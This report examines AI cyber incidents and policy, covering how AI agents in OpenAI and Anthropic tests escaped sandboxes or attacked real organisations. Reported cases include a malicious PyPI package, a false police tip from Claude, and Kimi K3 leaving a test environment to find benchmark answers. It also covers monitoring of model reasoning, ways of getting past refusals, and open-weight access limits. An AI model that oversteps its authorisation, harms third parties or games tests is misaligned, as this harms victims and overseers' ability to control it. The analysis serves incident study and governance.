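### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, within days, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which one. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

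OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, because agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator control of a group of research machines. While tracing this activity on 20 July, security staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

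In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair account of how the attack on OpenAI's systems was found, but it gives the team too much credit for discovering the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's network, OpenAI might have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

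Hugging Face also ran into the access limits meant to stop attackers. It asked leading commercial models to analyse its record of the attack, but their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking models had run without such filters. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but defenders need that approval before a break-in, while there is still time to wait for a decision.

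OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights, took ExploitGym offline and postponed its largest planned training run of this kind. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in training and tests that involve tools. If monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

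OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had refined its monitoring methods with hindsight, so the estimate may be too optimistic. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, even though that alert was correct, so the 30-minute rule may help more than the better monitor.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

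OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs and report what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As with the contractors in April, Anthropic had relied on a supplier's environment without checking it well enough.

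In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

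Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs. It began notifying the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Another report, on 9 October, covered less dramatic behaviour on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in a police form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. In other cases in the report, Claude models exploited flaws on outside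 servers and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for.

The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

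| Case | Who was affected | How long notice took | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and account holders on other services | Nine days for Hugging Face, which had already noticed | Stronger isolation, monitoring of reasoning, a rule for pausing tests |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Three organisations in the July report, and others in the January case | Three to four months for the earliest July-reported case; at least six months for the January case | Closer monitoring, and security requirements for outside testers |
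| Anthropic's tests on live websites | Philadelphia police and other website owners | Ten weeks for Anthropic to find the police tip | No live internet in internal tests until it confirms that monitoring works |

OpenAI's agents did the most extensive damage, but their victim, Hugging Face, learned of it sooner than the other victims did, mainly because it had good monitoring of its own. Smaller organisations may have to rely on the model's developer to tell them about a break-in.

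### Whether the models or the operators were at fault

In these cases, the models may have gone beyond what anyone had asked them to do, or the operators may have relied on a boundary that did not hold. In July, Anthropic leaned towards the second explanation for its own cases, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had reason to think that the systems it attacked were simulated.

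In September, Anthropic tested whether a mistaken belief had caused the attacks by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

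Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. For this model, clearer instructions might well have prevented the harm.

After these experiments, Anthropic changed its assessment and concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. A separate case supports the new assessment. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

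The case against OpenAI's models is stronger, because the agents had to break through a barrier to get out. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The agents' behaviour therefore depended partly on their circumstances, which the operator controls.

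OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that running the tests with minimal instructions was a serious mistake, since OpenAI could have kept the warnings about staying within bounds and still left the cyber filters off. But a hundredfold reduction would not be enough by itself for tests on this scale, because even if it had cut the 700 attackers to seven, those seven might still have broken in.

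Both explanations are partly right, but the balance differs between incidents. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, as the company itself believes. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they broke out, and staff then missed or underestimated the signs. The false police tip is mostly the operator's fault. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms on real websites. A sensible person with those instructions would still have known not to invent a witness.

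Better-behaved models would help, but developers can't yet rely on them. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet. A developer running thousands of tests should still expect some of its models to attempt such actions.

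Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after a run, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably detected the behaviour. OpenAI's plan depends heavily on reading its models' reasoning, so it also needs independent checks on their actions and network connections.

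### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. On this view, a developer must have adequate safeguards to protect the public as well as its customers, even when it is only testing a model.

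A company can foresee that agents might escape a sandbox without knowing which flaw they will use. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and its agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, but agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May, and staff had linked an ExploitGym run to suspicious network activity in June. OpenAI also monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not during these tests. It has conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

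## Rival developers and open-weight models: how long a limit lasts

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack because anyone, including attackers, can use the model without approval. Chinese developers have since published several stronger open-weight models. Limiting access to Claude or GPT holds an attacker back only until one of these models can do the same job.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

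A model's weights are files of numbers. Anyone who downloads them can copy them, pass them on and run them on private computers. The developer then permanently loses most of its controls, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A private user doesn't install the developer's classifiers and has no account to check or close, and any logs stay on the user's machine. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the old copies keep working.

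Training builds refusals into the weights, so they remain when the model is downloaded. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. AISI says this is often easy. The extra training may not be necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

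The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many users will rent them from a hosting company. That company could check its customers and filter their requests, but a customer who objects can look for another host with the same weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of its Kimi K3 under a custom licence. A licence may influence an established host, but it won't stop a criminal from running the model.

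### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. The table's American average for ExploitBench comes from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

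| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full control, out of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model progresses by crashing the program, then reading and changing its memory, and finally running code of its choice, which gives the attacker control. Kimi K3 reached some of the earlier stages but never the last. Its failure to reach the last stage is more reassuring than the score of 32 per cent, because running the attacker's code can lead to theft or spying, while a crash is a nuisance to the user.

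The network test is less reassuring. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 got through it in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

Real companies may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a customer would get. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on it because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability is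 based only on ExploitBench.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a separate test that supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, keeping track of its progress and recovering from failed approaches. It had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found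 GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. On 16 October, Epoch AI published an estimated lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the Chinese developer Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its cyber index at that time.

In July it was unclear whether open models could repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict this. The next two Chinese releases suggest that open models could.

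Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but below Claude Mythos 5's 78.0 per cent. Z.ai achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new model. It rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A developer that trains a model to find flaws for defensive purposes may therefore also make it better at exploiting them.

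Z.ai held the weights back for about two weeks of safety testing. During that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners had access to the model, in controlled environments. This arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, but two weeks is very little time to repair anything. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

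Moonshot followed on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cyber material from the training data and practice tasks, but kept general programming.

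*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained without the filtering of hacking material solved 90.5 per cent. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing it. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

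Moonshot's promise has the same weakness as Anthropic's rule about flaws that other models can find. It lets Moonshot publish any capability that the leading closed models already have, so each advance by Anthropic or OpenAI allows Moonshot to release a more capable model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, shows how capable those releases can now be. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, Moonshot's open model did about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

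### Estimating the protected period

A simple formula gives the time that a limit buys:

protected period = E − S, where E = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

S is the day the limit starts. Each A is the day another comparable model becomes available without effective limits, and E is the earliest of these days. A model is comparable if it can do the work the limit is meant to keep attackers from doing. It lacks effective limits if its weights are open, or if it is closed but an attacker can easily break its filters. Because E is the earliest date, one developer that publishes early determines it, even if all the others are careful.

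Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, the limit would last until some time between 7 October and 7 November. This assumes that the usual lag applied to Mythos Preview and that no closed rival with weak filters matched it sooner. AISI's July range of four to seven months would move the earliest date to 7 August. The table compares the dates based on Epoch AI's estimate with two events.

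| Basis | End of the protected period | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate: a lag of six to seven months | 7 October to 7 November | 183 to 214 |
| GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Around the end of August | About 145 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 in simulated networks | By 4 November | 211 |

K3.1 Pro fits the estimate closely. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases. Mythos 5 came out only in June, so this evidence suggests that its restrictions were effective for less than five months.

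The case for August is weaker. GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent is close to the 57.2 that Mosk reports for Mythos Preview, but the scores come from different testers, and GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the same two sources. Even with a similar score, GLM-5.3 may gain full control less often than Mythos Preview. The protected period probably ended at different times for different skills, perhaps earlier for exploit-writing than for attacks on whole networks.

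Defenders also learn late that a limit has ended. AISI published its comparison about five weeks after K3.1 Pro's weights were due to be released, and attackers had no reason to wait for it.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was premature in arguing in June that progress in open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. No published test had yet shown an open model at Mythos's level, and Mozilla and others used the delay to fix hundreds of flaws. But a delay helps only where someone fixes the flaws. Two days before the deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, most of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

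### A model of the best delay

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a developer should give a new model to defenders alone. It treats the decision as a game between the laboratory that owns the model, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window of W weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use the previous generation. If W = 0, both get the new model immediately. The laboratory can also keep it from both, which the paper calls an embargo.

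The other two players, a defender and an attacker, then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw, or wait for the patch and work out the flaw from what it changed, and then write an exploit. Each player tries one step per week, and the AI model it uses determines the chance of success.

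| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a 0.25 chance of being completed each week takes four weeks on average. The average time for a series of steps is the sum of 1 divided by each step's weekly chance. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to produce an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week to ship, or about 10 weeks. On average, the attacker finishes first, even though the defender has better odds at most steps. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or nearly 12 weeks, and the patch usually ships first.

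The payoffs between defender and attacker add up to zero. In each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, it gains 1 point multiplied by the share of systems without the patch, and the defender loses the same amount. The laboratory cares about the defender but also loses money by waiting:

laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − 0.05 × weeks of delay

The defender's welfare is its result in the race minus a small penalty for each step it takes. Landolt and colleagues calculate the best play for every possible window, working backwards from the last of 48 weeks, and pick the window with the highest payoff. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, this is 24 weeks. The window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 points and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, compared with releasing to both sides at once. The laboratory loses 1.2 points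 from the delay, which leaves a net gain of 2.28.

More generally, the paper finds that the gap between the attacker's and defender's models matters more than how good the models are. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent but the defender's welfare barely changes.

The 168-day figure depends heavily on the game's assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12. The game can handle at most three flaws, whereas Glasswing produced thousands, so it is of little help in judging how a repair backlog would change the answer. The weekly cost of delay has no basis in public data, and a higher cost shortens the window. GPT-5.1, an AI model, estimated the success rates from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert.

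The case for some delay is stronger. In trials that varied the success rates within the range of the panel's disagreement, a head start for the defender was best 95 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview and at least 80 per cent of the time for earlier models. But much of this result follows from the assumptions that the defender has more steps to complete and that no attacker has access during the head start. In April, a contractor's friends reportedly gained access on the first day. The game also has a single defender, who always gets the model, while most real defenders were outside Glasswing.

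### What changes if a rival releases sooner

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to later work, but their game is easy to extend. If a rival publishes an equally able model without limits in week 12, the attacker has the new ability from then on, whatever the first laboratory does. If that laboratory keeps its own model restricted until week 24, the last 12 weeks add nothing to the defender's lead and lower the laboratory's payoff by 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 points. It does better by releasing in week 12 too. Defenders outside its programme would also prefer this, because they would otherwise face attackers who had the rival's model.

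Now suppose that two laboratories can each choose when to release. Waiting 24 weeks is best for both if each expects the other to wait that long, but if each expects the other to release in week 12, both release then. The shorter wait determines how much protection there is, so a laboratory has reason to wait longer only if it can rely on the other to do the same. In real competition, the first to release also wins customers, which gives each laboratory a reason to release slightly before the other. The agreement to wait can then break down even if both would have preferred to keep it.

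A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. GLM-5.3's weights were due in about week 20 and K3.1 Pro's in week 30, so a rival cut the window short only if GLM-5.3 counts as comparable. Anthropic's own Fable 5 went on sale in week nine, but its filters kept it from ending the window. A rival that releases early with filters that hold up does much less damage than one that publishes its weights.

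### Limits on chips and on copying

Governments can also try to lengthen the protected period by making it harder for rivals to catch up. The United States has long restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for the chips if the data centre housing them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

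This could matter for cyber abilities in particular. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training, during which its score on Moonshot's exploit test more than doubled. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that if Moonshot lost all its rented chips, it would expect a year or more between major releases, about twice the present gap.

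But slowing Moonshot lengthens the protected period only if every other developer of comparable open models is also slow. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3, and Z.ai improved it by retraining an existing model, which suggests that a developer can make large gains with less hardware. Enforcement is also uncertain, since Constantin notes that the White House had already accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The rule arrived about two weeks after K3.1 Pro's weights were due, so it can delay the next model but doesn't affect K3.1 Pro.

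Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a leading model's answers. This is cheaper than discovering the same methods independently, and Fable 5's filters are meant to block it. In July The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at exploits than American models. This is plausible because a filtered model seldom outputs a working exploit, so a model trained on its answers would have few to learn from. If so, cyber filters protect against copying as well as direct misuse, and an approved customer's account becomes valuable to rival developers.

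Even if distillation were blocked, rival developers could still train their models to hack through practice. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so a developer can reward its model for each success without using any answers from Claude or GPT. GLM-5.3's training used practice tasks with automatic graders, some of them built by AI agents. Action against distillation may slow a rival's progress in general programming more than its progress in hacking.

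China could do more than either American measure to lengthen the protected period. In October it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. The measures were still a draft, open for public comment, and it is unclear whether they would cover a general-purpose model such as K3.1 Pro. If they did, they could stop a developer from publishing the weights at all, which matters more to the protected period than how fast the developer trains its models.

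### Open models as a defender's fallback

An open-weight model that ends the protected period also gives defenders a copy that no developer can change or withdraw. The June export order could not have switched off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a hospital's own server. The hospital could also keep sensitive code in-house and adapt the model to its own systems.

Price is another advantage of open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models were also weaker, but a water utility that wants to test its network every week may prefer one it can afford. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Programmes for selected defenders often miss these systems.

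Until the autumn, open models were a poor substitute for the abilities that the June order had removed. K3.1 Pro's results compared with those of Mythos 5 make open models a much stronger fallback, at least for testing a network. Woodward and Rogoyski had already concluded in August that this fallback was more capable than most people assume, but also more exposed to politics. Either American pressure on Moonshot or Chinese export controls could cut off later versions, which strengthens Woodward and Rogoyski's case for storing the weights in advance.

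An organisation that runs an open model also has to supply the safeguards the developer of a closed model would have provided. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Constantin recalls that in August the model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company that uses it to test its own network needs to isolate it strongly and have someone monitor it.

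The fallback is a good reason for defenders to use models that are already public, but a weaker reason for developers to publish stronger ones quickly, because attackers get the same files on the same day. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, equal access makes attacks more frequent and leaves the defender hardly better off. Open-weight developers could instead give defenders the model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but with a head start of months. Defenders would still get their fallback eventually, and more of them would have patched their systems by the time attackers got the model.

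## What shared controls across providers would require

If Anthropic expels a dishonest testing firm, OpenAI doesn't automatically hear about it. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous ability, the delay ends when a rival releases the same ability without limits. Closing these gaps would take:

- a common test for deciding which abilities to restrict
- approvals and expulsions that every developer recognises
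- equal records and review on every host
- prompt notice of incidents to the companies and governments affected
- an agreed response to developers who stay outside
- legal permission for competitors to cooperate.

American companies and officials have set up three arrangements that cover parts of this list, but none places much legal obligation on developers.

### The three arrangements and whom they bind

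President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 went on sale. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and choose those partners together with the government.

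The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep different groups from scanning the same software, check the flaws they find, and decide which repairs come first.

These instructions bind only federal agencies. The order expressly creates no right to enforce it in court, and its section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But that clause did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to shut down Fable 5. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted the substantial machinery it creates.

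In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to them, and worrying new abilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that learns of a jailbreak can warn its rivals through the Forum, but each company still decides what to share.

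The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, including for cyber risks and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

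The accord had no dates until 3 December. Each company must now have its internal team and auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January date, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

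| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies | Warnings about jailbreaks, threats and abilities | Each member chooses what to share |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers who volunteer | Testing, early access, repair of flaws | Binds agencies, not developers |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and audits | None |

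Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, belonged to the Forum when it made its agreement, but neither signed the accord. No Chinese developer is part of either.

### A common test for restricted abilities

With a common test, every developer's model would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and everyone would know in advance which results lead to a restriction. Developers would supply each model with its safeguards off, and the tester would return a score for each ability, such as taking over a network. Developers and officials could then use the same baseline when applying the draft severity scale to a jailbreak.

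Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three options for who should sort models into access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority but move slowly and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation publishing the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols.

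The comparison with the internet is optimistic. Companies follow internet protocols because equipment that doesn't use them can't communicate with everyone else's. But a developer that ignores an access tier loses nothing technically and may gain customers, so an independent body would need governments, hosts or large buyers to insist on its results.

The NSA's benchmark under the June order is the nearest thing to a common test in the United States, and it is classified. The NSA has good reasons to hide the tasks, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But developers can't show that the NSA set the threshold wrongly unless they can see how it did so. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, which the White House had decided to withhold.

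Secrecy matters more if the test has consequences. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after reviews that the public knew little about. It names no sources for this and doesn't identify the models. If this is right, companies already face something like a licensing test, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to firms they like and dislike. Officials could fix much of this by publishing the abilities tested, the scoring method and the threshold while keeping the tasks secret.

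OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can give each other access to their models. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's models for made-up facts and misaligned behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). But those models were already on sale to the public, and a test that decides whether to release a model has to happen before it goes on sale.

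Access for foreign testers has become less certain. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and the exclusion raised fears of protectionism among American developers.

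One missed test does limited harm. If missed tests become routine, British hospitals and banks will have to rely on another government's classified assessment of models that may be used against them. AISI would also find it harder to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, because it could compare them only with older closed models. If only American agencies can run a test, at most American developers will share it.

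### Recognising approvals and expulsions

Calder Security, the invented testing firm, had to prove its identity and its line of work separately to OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a shared system, one accredited body could check those facts and issue a credential that every developer accepts. The body would pass on the firm's legal name, the kinds of work it may do, and the credential's expiry date. Developers wouldn't need the passport photos and client references the body had checked. Each developer could still add requirements for its strongest models.

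No such credential exists. The closest official step is the June order's provision for choosing trusted partners together with the government. It covers early access to a new model and doesn't require one developer to accept another's customers.

Expulsions are harder to share than approvals. If Anthropic expels Calder for attacking a stranger's systems, OpenAI would want to know the same day. But if each developer automatically banned every firm the other expelled, mistakes would spread. Suppose two developers serve the same 5,000 honest firms, and each wrongly expels 1 per cent of them in a year. If they decide independently, the probability that a firm loses both services is 0.01 × 0.01, so on average fewer than one firm does. If each automatically bans the firms the other expels, the probability is 1 − 0.99², and about 100 firms lose both.

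In practice, the two companies' mistakes would overlap more than this, since unusual but legitimate work can alarm both. The difference is still large enough to be a reason against automatic bans. A better rule would have the second developer suspend only the firm's riskiest permissions for a few days, examine its own records and make its own decision. The first developer's message would need to give a reason and summarize the evidence, and the firm would need a way to appeal to someone outside both companies. OpenAI's mistaken removal of verified accounts this autumn would have done much more damage if every other developer had copied it.

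A shared register would also list the people allowed to use powerful attack tools. Foreign intelligence services would want it to steal those people's logins and to recruit them. The safest design would let a developer look up one applicant at a time but never download the whole list.

### Equal records on every host

A customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can pick the host with the weakest checks. To treat customers the same way on every host, developers and hosts would have to agree on how long to keep records, who reviews a flagged request, and what that reviewer knows about the customer. Each developer now negotiates these terms with each host, and Amazon Bedrock still lacks the review that Anthropic's verification programme requires.

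The accord could help here, but of the three large hosts of Claude, only Google signed it. The January standards for internal controls could require signatories to put the same conditions in their contracts with the other two, Amazon and Microsoft. Signatories could then enforce those conditions by contract instead of relying on a voluntary promise.

The new auditors could then send the same 100 staged requests for help with attacks through each host. If reviewers catch 90 on one host and 40 on another, the second is the better choice for attackers, regardless of the hosts' privacy policies. Comparing how much misuse each host catches would be a more useful standard than requiring equal storage periods, because automatic systems such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can look for misuse without giving staff the text. The auditors could measure whether these systems catch as much as human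 reviewers.

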